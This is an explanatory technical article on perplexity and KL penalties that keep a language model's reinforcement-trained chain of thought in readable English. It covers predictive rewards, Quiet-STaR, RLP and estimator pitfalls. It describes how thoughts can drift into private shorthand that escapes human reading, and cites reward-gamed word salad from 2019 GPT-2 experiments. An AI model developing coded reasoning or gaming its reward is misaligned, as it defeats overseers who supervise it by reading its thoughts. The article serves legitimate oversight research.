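# Fluency and KL penalties that keep a language model's rewarded thoughts in natural language

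## Thoughts rewarded for predicting text, and why their wording can drift

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It does better on many hard problems if it first writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, or a thought for short. Developers mostly train these thoughts by rewarding correct final answers, which works for mathematics and programming because software can check the answers. Other methods need no checker because they reward a thought by how much it raises the probability of text that someone has already written, such as the next sentence of a web page or the reference answer to an exam question.

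The reward for predicting text does not depend on whether the thought is readable English. Some research groups add a penalty for text to which an ordinary language model assigns low probability, because people who hope to supervise AI systems by reading their thoughts need those thoughts to stay legible. Other groups leave the penalty out because it conflicts with the reward.

### The predictive reward

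Call the context $x$, the thought $z$ and the target text $y$. A policy, which is the model in its role as writer, draws the thought at random from a distribution $\pi(z \mid x)$. A reader, often the same network, then gives the target text a probability $p(y \mid x, z)$. The predictive reward is

$$r(z) = \log p(y \mid x, z) - b$$

where the baseline $b$ is usually either the log-probability of $y$ without any thought or the average over several thoughts sampled for the same context.

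For example, a detective story might break off just before the culprit's name. Without a thought from the policy, the reader gives the true name a probability of 0.10. The policy then writes that only the gardener had a key to the cellar, and the probability rises to 0.25. The reward is ln 0.25 − ln 0.10, or about 0.92 nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms; one bit is 0.693 nats.) If a thought pointed to the wrong suspect and halved the probability to 0.05, the reward would be −0.69 nats.

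The logarithm makes the reward depend only on the ratio between the two probabilities, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.0025 also gives a reward of 0.92. This matters for long targets. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared the log-probability with the plain probability as a reward. On long mathematical proofs, models learned essentially nothing from the plain probability, because the chance of reproducing a whole reference proof word for word is close to zero. The log-probability still gave a usable signal.

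### Why the thought needs reinforcement learning

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters using a gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would alter the score. When the model samples a thought, the parameters set the probabilities of the tokens, but a random draw picks each token. A tiny change in the probabilities either leaves the drawn token the same or swaps it for a different one, so no gradient can be traced back through the draw. In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) tried a standard workaround, the Gumbel-Softmax trick, which replaces the hard choice with a smooth approximation, but the gradients vanished over many consecutive tokens.

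In reinforcement learning, the policy instead writes several thoughts, the reader scores them, and the update makes each thought more or less probable in proportion to its reward. In the detective story, the reader might give the true name a probability of 0.25 after a thought about the key and 0.10 after a different thought. If the baseline is the average of the two log-probabilities, the thoughts earn +0.46 and −0.46, so the policy becomes more likely to write the first and less likely to write the second.

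When one network both writes and reads, its full gradient for a given $x$ and $y$, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues set it out, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}\big[\log p(y \mid x, z)\,\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

The part with $\nabla \log \pi$ trains the writer by trial and error. The remaining part is ordinary supervised learning, which trains the reader to predict the target better from the writer's thought. Some methods drop the supervised part, but if the writer and reader share parameters, any update to the writer also changes the reader.

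### Quiet-STaR

Zelikman and colleagues were early in applying this idea to general text rather than curated questions and answers. They continued training the open model Mistral 7B, mainly on OpenWebMath, a set of technical web pages. After every token of a page, the model writes a short thought between two special markers. A small added network, the mixing head, sets how much weight to give the prediction made after the thought and how much to give the one made without it. The reward for a thought is the log-probability it gives the next few true tokens, minus the average for all thoughts sampled at that position. The researchers scored several tokens ahead so that a thought would depend less on the exact next word and more on the meaning of what follows. They also discarded negative rewards, which made training more stable but may have introduced some bias.

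The model's accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, which contains multiple-choice questions, without any training on these tasks. Prediction hardly improved for the average token on a web page. It improved mostly for tokens that were hard to predict, such as the name of a theorem about to appear in a proof.

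The researchers used "no explicit regularization" towards thoughts that people can interpret, and expected them to be partly understandable only because they come from a transformer trained on human language. The paper's examples partly support this. Before a passage on how to make magnesium nitride, the model wrote a fragment about the equation of the reaction and broke off in the middle of the formula. Before the words "trickiest for students" it wrote "in some sense - to be the more difficult", which is closer to a rough draft of the continuation than to reasoning. The researchers had the impression that thoughts became more coherent when the reward covered more tokens ahead, but did not measure this. They also warn that nobody can know whether a thought accurately represents the model's internal processing.

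These thoughts stayed close to English, but that offers little reassurance because the training was very short. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (Huang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 0.2 million tokens. The design also kept the model near its starting point for reasons unrelated to legibility. Zelikman and colleagues had tried separate output layers for thinking and for predicting, but training became too unstable for the model to learn anything, so they removed nearly everything that could transform the original model's outputs.

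Later work changed the reward and the length of the thought. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a model reason at length before a single prediction and gave a reward of 1 if the prediction was correct and 0 otherwise. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, kept the log-probability but compared it with a no-thought baseline. Huang and colleagues shortened the thoughts in stages until the model could do without them.

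### Why the reward is indifferent to wording

The thought affects the reward only through $p(y \mid x, z)$. If "only the gardener had a key" and "gdnr key key" both raise the probability of the true name to 0.25, both earn 0.92 nats. English still starts with a large advantage, because the reader was trained on human text, the policy begins by writing English, and reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the policy samples. A private shorthand therefore has to develop in small steps, each of which must raise the reward slightly or at least leave it unchanged.

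A reader that keeps learning makes such steps easier. Suppose the policy occasionally writes "gdnr" in stories where the gardener is the culprit. The supervised part of the gradient trains the reader on what "gdnr" predicts. The shorthand then scores better, so the policy writes it more often, which gives the reader more practice with it. Zelikman and colleagues identified the same circularity as a source of instability, because the value of a thought depends on a mapping from thoughts to predictions that the model learns from its own thoughts. Freezing the reader would break the loop, but the policy could still find odd strings that happen to work on the frozen reader.

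### Measuring distance from ordinary text

Researchers generally use a reference model to measure how far a thought has moved from natural language. This is a frozen language model, usually the one that training started from.

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the reference model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A text would have a perplexity of 20 if the model gave each of its tokens a probability of 1/20. Gibberish has high perplexity, but so does good English that contains rare names or an unexpected idea.

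Entropy describes a single distribution and needs no reference model. It is the average of $-\log \pi(z \mid x)$ over thoughts drawn from the policy, and it measures how spread out the policy's choices are. A policy that always writes the same thought has zero entropy, whether that thought is fluent text or gibberish.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(z \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid x)\big]$$

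The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its value depends on their order. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two words and the trained policy uses one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37 nats from policy to reference and 0.51 nats from reference to policy.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) defines language drift as the KL divergence from the distribution of human language to the model. It proves that reinforcement learning on correct answers sets no upper limit on drift, even if the expected reward never falls during training, whereas supervised training on a fixed set of examples does set one. The proof concerns rewards for correctness, but the point also applies to rewards for predictive log-probability, as long as the reader can change. Suppose the reader starts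 to ignore the thought and gives the target the probability it gave before, averaged over thoughts. The expected log-probability does not fall, because the log of an average is at least the average of the logs, and the thoughts can now be anything without affecting the reward.

The theorem concerns only what the reward permits, and Sullivan and Koller say that reinforcement learning does not by itself cause drift. Their definition of drift is also broader than it sounds. Measured in that direction, the divergence grows whenever the model stops producing some of the things people would write, so a model that always wrote the same flawless English sentence could also drift without limit.

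To see what happens in practice, Sullivan and Koller trained three small models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, using reinforcement learning for some runs and supervised training for others. They cut each thought off at successive points and asked three outside models, which weren't shown the question, to guess the answer it was leading to. For Llama and Gemma, the outside models guessed worse from the reinforcement-trained thoughts than from the supervised ones. For Qwen, there was practically no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems before training, so Sullivan and Koller infer that drift appears when a model has to discover new behaviour. That is plausible, but three models on one dataset are weak evidence. For Llama and Gemma, separate reinforcement runs of the same model were also worse at reading each other's thoughts than separate supervised runs were,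 as one would expect if each run developed its own habits.

Evidence from larger models is mixed. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, all trained on outcomes, often mixed nonsensical phrases and stray foreign characters into their thoughts before giving a coherent answer. A later research note, *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, reran the R1 test through a different hosting company and got an average illegibility score of 2.30, compared with 4.30 in the original. No thought scored above 5 in the rerun, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original. Some of the apparent drift may therefore come from how a company serves the model.

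### Three ways to drift

The clearest examples are older and come from a picture game. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained a speaker network to describe one of two pictures so that a listener network could pick it out. Both networks received a reward when the listener chose correctly. The message corresponds to the thought, and the listener corresponds to the reader.

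Training on the reward alone can break a speaker's grammar. One speaker that first learned from human captions and was then trained only on the reward produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the word. Its messages had a log-probability of −442 under a pretrained language model, compared with about −9 for a speaker trained only on captions, so a reference model can easily detect this kind of drift. Adding a KL term towards the pretrained model brought the log-probability to about −12.

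Text can also stay fluent while its words change meaning. One speaker used "tree" for the ground. Another wrote "Mike has a hat" when that was true of both pictures, and the listener still chose correctly, presumably because the pair had given the sentence some further meaning during training. The clearest evidence comes from a version of the game in which the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was English and true. When training adjusted only that choice, human listeners succeeded 92% of the time and the trained listener 88%. When training also adjusted both networks' vision components, the trained listener rose to 96% and the humans fell to 88%. The gap is modest, but every message was still a human caption, so a test of fluency alone would have found little wrong.

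Thoughts can also shrink to almost nothing, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw with the predictive reward itself. On long proofs, the thoughts of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 474 tokens to 9, formatting included, and those of a Qwen model of the same size fell from 226 to 5. Thoughts this short may be legible, but they contain hardly anything to read. The models ended up predicting about as well as models given supervised training without thoughts. The researchers found that longer thoughts initially went with lower probabilities for the reference answer, which explains why the thoughts first shrank. They have no complete explanation for why the thoughts later grew back on short-answer mathematics but not on proofs.

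### Four views on the penalty

Researchers differ over how to handle this drift. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) presents Markovian training, which uses a KL penalty to keep the thoughts close to what the pretrained model would write and gives its reader only the thought. Hatamizadeh and colleagues train on the predictive reward alone, without a KL penalty. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for putting a network's internal activations into words. It relies mainly on a readable starting point for training, with a penalty as support. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) combines a language-model score for fluency with a check on meaning, which tests whether the text still fits a picture.

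## What a perplexity penalty and a KL penalty each optimise

A perplexity penalty and a KL penalty both compare a thought with what the reference model would write, but they lead to different policies. Under a perplexity penalty, the best policy always writes the same good thought in a given context. The best policy under a KL penalty keeps much of the reference model's variety but shifts it towards thoughts that predict well.

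### The two objectives

Let $R(z)$ be the predictive reward of a thought and let $\pi_0$ be the reference model, written $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ above. With a perplexity penalty of weight λ, training maximises

$$J_{\mathrm{PPL}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}[R(z)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}[\log \pi_0(z \mid x)]$$

The log-probabilities are negative, so the λ term is a charge that grows as the thought becomes less probable under the reference model. With a KL penalty of weight β, training maximises

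$$J_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}[R(z)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The average of $-\log \pi_0$ over thoughts drawn from the policy is called the cross-entropy. Adding and subtracting $\log \pi$ splits it into two familiar quantities:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[-\log \pi_0] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log \pi - \log \pi_0] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[-\log \pi] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + H(\pi)$$

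Here $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy. A perplexity penalty of weight λ is therefore a KL penalty of weight λ plus an entropy penalty of weight λ. The policy can reduce the perplexity penalty by writing more probable text, but also by writing the same text every time.

Suppose someone compresses the policy's thoughts with a code designed for the reference model. The cross-entropy is the average length of the compressed thoughts, and the entropy is the shortest average length any code could achieve. As the RLHF Book's *Q&A 2* explains, the KL divergence is the extra length from using a code built for the wrong distribution. A perplexity penalty applies to the full compressed length, while a KL penalty applies only to the extra length.

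*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that in ordinary supervised training, minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising KL divergence, because the text comes from a dataset whose entropy is fixed. When the penalties are applied to a model's thoughts, the text comes from the policy, whose entropy changes during training, so a perplexity penalty and a KL penalty are not equivalent.

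### The best policy under each penalty

Suppose the reader is frozen, so that each thought has a fixed reward in a given context. The perplexity objective is then a weighted average:

$$J_{\mathrm{PPL}}(\pi) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\big[R(z) + \lambda \log \pi_0(z \mid x)\big]$$

An average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, so the best policy puts all its probability on the thought with the highest value in the brackets, or splits it in any way among thoughts that tie for highest. The policy can write a different thought for each context, but varying the thought within one context never raises the average.

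Under a KL penalty, a thought becomes more expensive the more often the policy writes it, because the charge includes $\log \pi(z \mid x)$. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, derives the best policy in a few steps. First, collect everything inside one logarithm:

$$J_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi) = -\beta \sum_z \pi(z \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(z \mid x)}{\pi_0(z \mid x)\, e^{R(z)/\beta}}$$

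The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z = \sum_z \pi_0(z \mid x)\, e^{R(z)/\beta}$, turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(z \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(z \mid x)\, e^{R(z)/\beta}, \qquad J_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. A baseline that depends only on the context does not change $\pi^*$, because it multiplies every weight and their sum by the same factor.

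When λ = β, both optima depend on the same score, $R + \beta \log \pi_0$. The perplexity-optimal policy always produces the thought with the highest score. The KL-optimal policy samples thoughts with probability proportional to $\pi_0 e^{R/\beta} = e^{(R + \beta \log \pi_0)/\beta}$, so it produces that same thought most often.

Neither penalty rules out gibberish completely, because language models give almost every string some probability and the penalty is therefore finite. If one thought is a thousand times less probable than another under the reference model, it needs 6.9β more reward to be equally common under the policy that maximises KL-penalised reward. These results hold only while the reader stays frozen.

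### A worked example

In a simplified version of the detective story, the policy has only three thoughts to choose from. The generic one is that the culprit is about to be named. The specific one is that only the gardener had a key. The coded one is "gdnr key key", which now has the highest reward because the reader has learned what it predicts.

| | Generic | Specific | Coded |
|---|---|---|---|
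| Reference probability | 0.70 | 0.299 | 0.001 |
| Reward (nats) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| KL optimum, β = 1 | 53% | 46% | 0.5% |
| KL optimum, β = 0.5 | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| KL optimum, β = 0.1 | under 0.01% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| Perplexity optimum, λ = 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Perplexity optimum, λ = 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Perplexity optimum, λ = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

For β = 0.5, the KL weights are 0.70 × e^0.2 = 0.855, 0.299 × e^1.6 = 1.481 and 0.001 × e^4 = 0.055. Dividing each by their total of 2.391 gives the percentages. For λ = 0.5, the perplexity scores are −0.08, 0.20 and −1.45, so the optimal policy always produces the specific thought, which has the highest score.

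Under both penalties, the coded thought overtakes the specific one at a weight of about 0.21. With the perplexity penalty, its share jumps from 0% to 100% at that weight. With the KL penalty, its share rises gradually, from 2% at β = 0.5 to 13% at β = 0.3 and 48% at β = 0.21. A researcher who lowered β in steps would see coded thoughts in the samples before they became more common than specific ones. A higher β keeps coded thoughts rare but loses some predictive reward.

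The example also shows the effect of penalising variety. A policy that always writes the specific thought produces fluent text, but its KL divergence from the reference model is 1.21 nats because the reference model writes that thought only 30% of the time. At a weight of 0.5, the KL objective gives this repetitive policy 0.20 and the mixed policy in the table 0.44. The perplexity objective reverses the order, giving the repetitive policy 0.20 and the mixed one 0.06.

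No real thought of fifty tokens has a probability near the 0.70 in the example, so each column is better understood as a family of wordings with the same meaning. The KL optimum adds up the probabilities of all the wordings in a family, whereas the perplexity optimum counts only the best one, so an idea that people can express in a thousand ways gains nothing from the other 999. This gives stock phrases an advantage, though experiments would have to show whether thoughts become generic in practice.

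### The KL optimum as Bayesian inference

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) also interpret the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior distribution by how well each possibility explains the evidence, then rescales the result to sum to one. In this interpretation, the reference model is the prior, $e^{R/\beta}$ is the evidence and the best policy is the posterior.

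Their derivation needs a reward that is never positive, so that its exponential can serve as a probability. Their example is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. The predictive reward already has the right form if one leaves out the baseline, because the exponential of $\log p(y \mid x, z)$ is simply $p(y \mid x, z)$. At β = 1 this gives

$$\pi^*(z \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)}{\sum_{z'} \pi_0(z' \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z')}$$

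This is the probability that the reference model wrote the thought $z$, given that the text continued with $y$. In the example, the coded thought makes the culprit's name 7.4 times as probable as without a thought. That is strong evidence, but the prior is 0.1%, so the posterior is only 0.5%. Setting β = 0.1 raises the evidence to the tenth power, as if ten independent clues had all supported the same thought, so the prior hardly matters.

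The formula fits the training problem imperfectly because the posterior depends on the target text, and the policy has to write its thought before that text is available. If a context could continue in several ways, the policy's reward is an average over the continuations, and its best distribution is a compromise between them. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) addresses this problem with two distributions over thoughts, one conditioned on the answer and the other only on the question. A KL term on the thought keeps the two close.

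Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to argue that reward alone is the wrong objective for a language model. With no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward. Better exploration or a perfect reward would not change this, because nothing in the objective favours keeping a distribution over texts. They cite studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks in which reward maximisation made text less fluent and less diverse. Other methods match a target distribution without reinforcement learning and avoid this problem. Korbak and colleagues take this as evidence that KL-penalised training works because of the divergence.

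A perplexity penalty changes which text scores highest, but the model still collapses onto that text. It is less clear that the collapse matters for thoughts, because they are a means to a prediction. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge a case for wanting only the single best output in tasks such as translation, but reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

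Variety in thoughts also helps the policy learn, which is a more practical reason to want it. If all the thoughts sampled for a context are identical, each gets the average reward and the policy learns nothing. A policy that collapses early may keep producing a mediocre thought and never sample the better one. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), which uses a KL penalty towards a teacher model, describes the entropy part of the penalty as a bonus that stabilises exploration.

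Researchers can add a separate entropy bonus to a perplexity penalty. If the penalty has weight λ and the bonus has weight α, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_0^{\lambda/\alpha} e^{R/\alpha}$, and the KL penalty is the special case α = λ. Researchers can also use both penalties at once. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) rewards a model for text whose tokens a second model assigns high probability, and adds a KL penalty towards a reference policy.

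Korbak and colleagues admit that their account offers little guidance on choosing β. The predictive reward does single out β = 1, the value at which each piece of evidence counts once, but that value is not guaranteed to produce readable thoughts.

### Training without the penalty in 2019

KL penalties were in use well before long chains of thought. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue book passages in a positive tone. In one experiment, a classifier trained on Amazon reviews provided the reward.

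Without a KL penalty, the policy produced the same string for three unrelated passages, including "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Korbak and colleagues later described this collapse. With an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty, the output varied more but was still gibberish, full of "instantly" and "Love this ride". Both policies averaged a score of about +8, meaning that the classifier rated their output 99.97% likely to be positive.

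A KL penalty combines an entropy bonus with the reference model's log-probability. The result shows that the entropy bonus does not keep text readable, so the log-probability term has to do that. However, the classifier was easy to exploit because it was trained on ordinary reviews and could not be expected to score word salad sensibly. A predictive reward is harder to exploit because the target text is real, though odd strings may still work on a frozen reader model.

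Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the KL penalty: it acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy within the range of text where the reward model is reliable, and it makes continuations coherent and relevant to the passage. A bug in their training showed how little the penalty constrains content. The bug reversed the reward but still kept the model close to natural language. The model's output stayed fluent, but it learned to write sexually explicit text, which the human raters had been told to rate very low.

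The team also checked how close training came to the theoretical optimum, estimating the best possible reward by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by $e^{R/\beta}$. After two million training samples, a small GPT-2 model still fell well short of that reward, though longer training closed most of the gap. Percentages like those in the table above therefore describe the optimum that training approaches, and a real run may stop long before reaching it.

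Runs with the same β could end at quite different divergences, so the researchers sometimes set a target divergence and let the software adjust β. Whenever the measured divergence was at least 20% above the target, β rose by 2% per update. Their targets were 10 nats for positive tone and 6 nats for vivid description, over 24-token continuations. Lambert reports that most implementations now use a fixed β, and that a KL penalty towards a reference model is still the most popular way to restrain this kind of training in 2026.

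### Estimating the divergence from samples

Computing the KL divergence exactly would require summing over every thought the policy could write. Training software instead estimates it by summing $\log \pi - \log \pi_0$ over the tokens of thoughts sampled from the policy. This estimate is right on average, but *Better Estimation of the Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* reports that it is very noisy and can even be negative, which a true KL divergence never is.

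The three-thought example shows how large the noise can be. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy's true divergence is 0.28 nats. A single sample gives an estimate of −0.67 for the generic thought, 0.73 for the specific thought, and 3.13 for the coded thought, which appears about once in 44 samples.

A popular alternative is $\rho - 1 - \log \rho$, where $\rho = \pi_0 / \pi$. The ratio averages one over the policy's samples, so $\rho - 1$ averages zero and the estimate stays unbiased. The estimate is also never negative. In the example it gives 0.29, 0.21 and 2.17 for the three thoughts, and the standard deviation drops from 0.80 to 0.29.

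### In the reward or in the loss

Training software can apply the KL penalty to the reward or to the loss. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted it from the reward, so reinforcement learning treated it like any other part of the score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, usually does the same. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is used to train many reasoning models, adds the penalty to the loss, the quantity that the software differentiates directly.

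The choice sounds like a technicality, but it can change what the policy learns. An update to the policy affects the divergence in two ways: it alters the log-probability of each thought, and it alters how often the policy samples that thought. Differentiating a sampled estimate captures only the change in log-probability. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that for the simple estimate this part averages exactly zero:

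$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}[\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x)] = \sum_z \nabla \pi(z \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

A researcher who puts the simple estimate in the loss has therefore added noise and no penalty at all. The $\rho$ estimate does pull the policy towards the reference model, but Tang and Munos find that its gradient belongs to $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, the divergence in the opposite order. The best policy is then

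$$\pi(z \mid x) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_0(z \mid x)}{c - R(z)}$$

where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. For the three thoughts at β = 0.5, this formula gives the generic thought 18%, the specific thought 12% and the coded thought 69%. With the intended penalty the coded thought had 2%.

The reversed divergence penalises the policy for neglecting text that the reference model would write. Once the policy has kept some probability on each such text, it can put the rest on gibberish with no further penalty. The intended order penalises that gibberish heavily, which is what legibility requires.

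The 69% comes from treating a whole thought as one choice, so it doesn't predict the result of a real training run. Real software works token by token, and Tang and Munos show that the token-level version does not match the gradient of any standard divergence between whole sequences. A policy that starts at the reference model would also write the coded thought only once in a thousand samples, so it might take a long time to find the reward.

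Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the combinations on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on competition mathematics. Putting the simple estimate in the reward gives the correct gradient, and training was stable. Putting it in the loss made training unstable at several values of β. Training collapsed with the $\rho$ estimate in the reward but was stable with it in the loss, despite the biased gradient. The correct gradient also led to better scores, both on mathematics and on college science questions outside the training data. The formula suggests that the GRPO-style penalty allows less readable thoughts, but these experiments measured accuracy and stability and did not test this.

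Whether the KL penalty is in the reward or the loss also affects which tokens training discourages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the main reward arrives at the end of the text while the KL penalty applies to each token. An early token can lead the policy into a strange phrase that is penalised only later. If the penalty is in the reward, training can assign part of that later penalty to the early token. Tang and Munos point out that token-level losses miss this effect.

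### Which tokens, what length and which prompt

When a model writes both a thought and an answer, the penalty can cover the thought alone or the whole output. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers models trained to agree with the majority answer among their own samples, with a penalty summed over all tokens. The reward depends only on the answer, so a model can raise it with the least penalty by changing the few answer tokens and leaving the long reasoning nearly as it was. The thoughts would then stay close to the reference model's but have little to do with the answer.

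The predictive reward prevents this shortcut because the target text is given, not sampled from the policy. But if the reader and writer share parameters, ordinary words can still take on new meanings despite a penalty on the thought's tokens.

The software can also sum the penalty over a thought's tokens or average it. A summed perplexity penalty favours short thoughts, because every token adds to it, even in ordinary text. If the reference model gives each token a probability of about one in three, each token adds 1.1 nats before weighting. At λ = 0.01, the penalty is then 1.1 nats for a thought of 100 tokens and 0.22 nats for a thought of 20. The first is more than the 0.92 nats that the clue about the key added to the reward in the earlier example. A summed KL penalty favours short thoughts only to the extent that the policy departs from the reference model at each token. If the policy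 is identical to the reference model, the penalty is zero at any length.

Averaging the penalty over tokens removes the direct penalty on length, but it lets the policy dilute heavily penalised tokens with filler. Five coded tokens with a penalty of 7 nats each average 7 nats. If the policy adds 95 filler tokens at 0.5 nats each, the average drops to about 0.8 even though the code is still there. The formula for $\pi^*$ also assumes a summed penalty, because the divergence between whole thoughts is a sum over tokens. Averaging in effect divides β by the length of the thought, so long thoughts can depart further from the reference model.

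Papers differ more than their formulas suggest in how they normalise the penalty over tokens. Lambert describes three conventions for a penalty in the loss. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens in each output, another method divides by the total number of tokens in the batch, and a third divides by a fixed maximum length. The same β can therefore produce very different penalties in two papers.

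The penalty also depends on the context given to the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues gave it the same passage as the policy, which is why the penalty could keep continuations on topic. If the reference model were given the thought without the story, it would score only the thought's plausibility as free-standing text. The word "gardener" might have a probability of 1 in 50 after a story about a gardener and 1 in 50,000 without it. The difference is 6.9 nats, about as much as the whole penalty for the coded thought in the example. Omitting the story would therefore penalise the specific details that make a thought useful, even when they are in plain English.

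## The case for leaving the penalty out: reinforcement as a pretraining objective

A KL penalty needs a reference model, which takes up memory and has to score every thought. In October 2025, Hatamizadeh and colleagues, a team led by NVIDIA, introduced RLP (Reinforcement Learning Pre-training), which applies the predictive reward to ordinary documents late in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They left the penalty out of their main runs by setting the KL weight to zero. When they tested a penalty, it slightly lowered accuracy.

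### How RLP rewards a thought

The training software picks one token at random from each document and shows the model the text before it. A prompt asks the model to think briefly about what should come next. The model writes 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each. The same network then reads the text together with a thought and gives the true next token a probability. A slowly updated copy of the network gives that token a probability from the text alone. The reward is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

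$$r(z) = \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z) - \log p_\phi(y \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\phi$ for the copy's. In the detective story, the probability of 0.25 would come from the network and the 0.10 from the copy.

The copy starts identical to the network. After each update, its parameters move 0.1% of the way towards the network's current ones, so it lags by hundreds of updates. Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that a frozen copy would fall too far behind to be a fair comparison, while a copy that followed the network too closely would shrink the reward towards zero.

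The software then subtracts the average reward of the 16 thoughts and multiplies the result by 16/15 to correct for each thought being included in its own average. RLP leaves out the supervised part of the gradient, so nothing directly trains the network to read its own thoughts. This weakens the feedback between writing and reading thoughts that can build up a shorthand, but some feedback remains because the same parameters do both.

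### Why the copy and the clipping do not restrain wording

The slow copy scores only the next token of the document and is never given the thought, so its output is the same whether the network wrote "only the gardener had a key" or "gdnr key key". It is therefore not a reference model, though it is easy to mistake for one.

The copy even drops out of the update. Write $s_i$ for the network's log-probability after thought $i$, $\bar{s}$ for the average over the 16 thoughts, and $c$ for the copy's log-probability. Then the score that drives the update is

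$$A_i = \tfrac{16}{15}\big[(s_i - c) - (\bar{s} - c)\big] = \tfrac{16}{15}(s_i - \bar{s})$$

If the copy gave the culprit's name a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.10, every reward would rise by 0.69 nats, and the differences between the thoughts' rewards would stay the same. Under the published formulas, the copy therefore changes the reward that researchers see during training but not what the model learns.

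RLP also uses clipping, a standard way to limit the size of an update. Clipping compares each thought token's current probability with its probability when the model sampled it, and removes the incentive to push the ratio beyond a set limit. The comparison restarts with every batch of thoughts, so with a 20% limit, a token that began at 1 in 1,000 could still pass 50% after 35 updates. A KL penalty, by contrast, always measures from the same starting model. In the published pseudocode, the clip never takes effect because the network makes only one update per batch, and the ratio is exactly one when the software computes the gradient.

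### Why a penalty might be unnecessary

One argument for leaving the KL penalty out of RLP is that its reward comes from real text. Ziegler and colleagues used a KL penalty partly to keep their policy where a learned reward model was reliable, and RLP has no learned reward model to exploit. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that a thought's expected reward equals how much it improves prediction of real text, compared with the copy. Confidence in a wrong token lowers the reward. They contrast RLP with training on human preferences, which often pulls a model away from natural language.

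The argument works for the model's predictions, but the reward is still indifferent to the wording of the thoughts.

A better argument is that the starting model may not be worth staying close to. Dong and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter model already trained to reason about mathematics problems. On the easiest of three test sets, it predicted 41.6% of tokens correctly when it answered directly and only 3.3% when it reasoned first. After training without a KL penalty, it reached 45.1% with reasoning. In *Reinforcement Mid-Training*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in two untrained models, which averaged 3.1% and 6.0% when they reasoned first. Unfamiliarity with the task probably explains some of this, but the models clearly needed to change a lot. A penalty that kept their thoughts close to the old ones could hinder that change. How much would depend on the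 penalty's weight, since a model can learn to think about different things and still write English.

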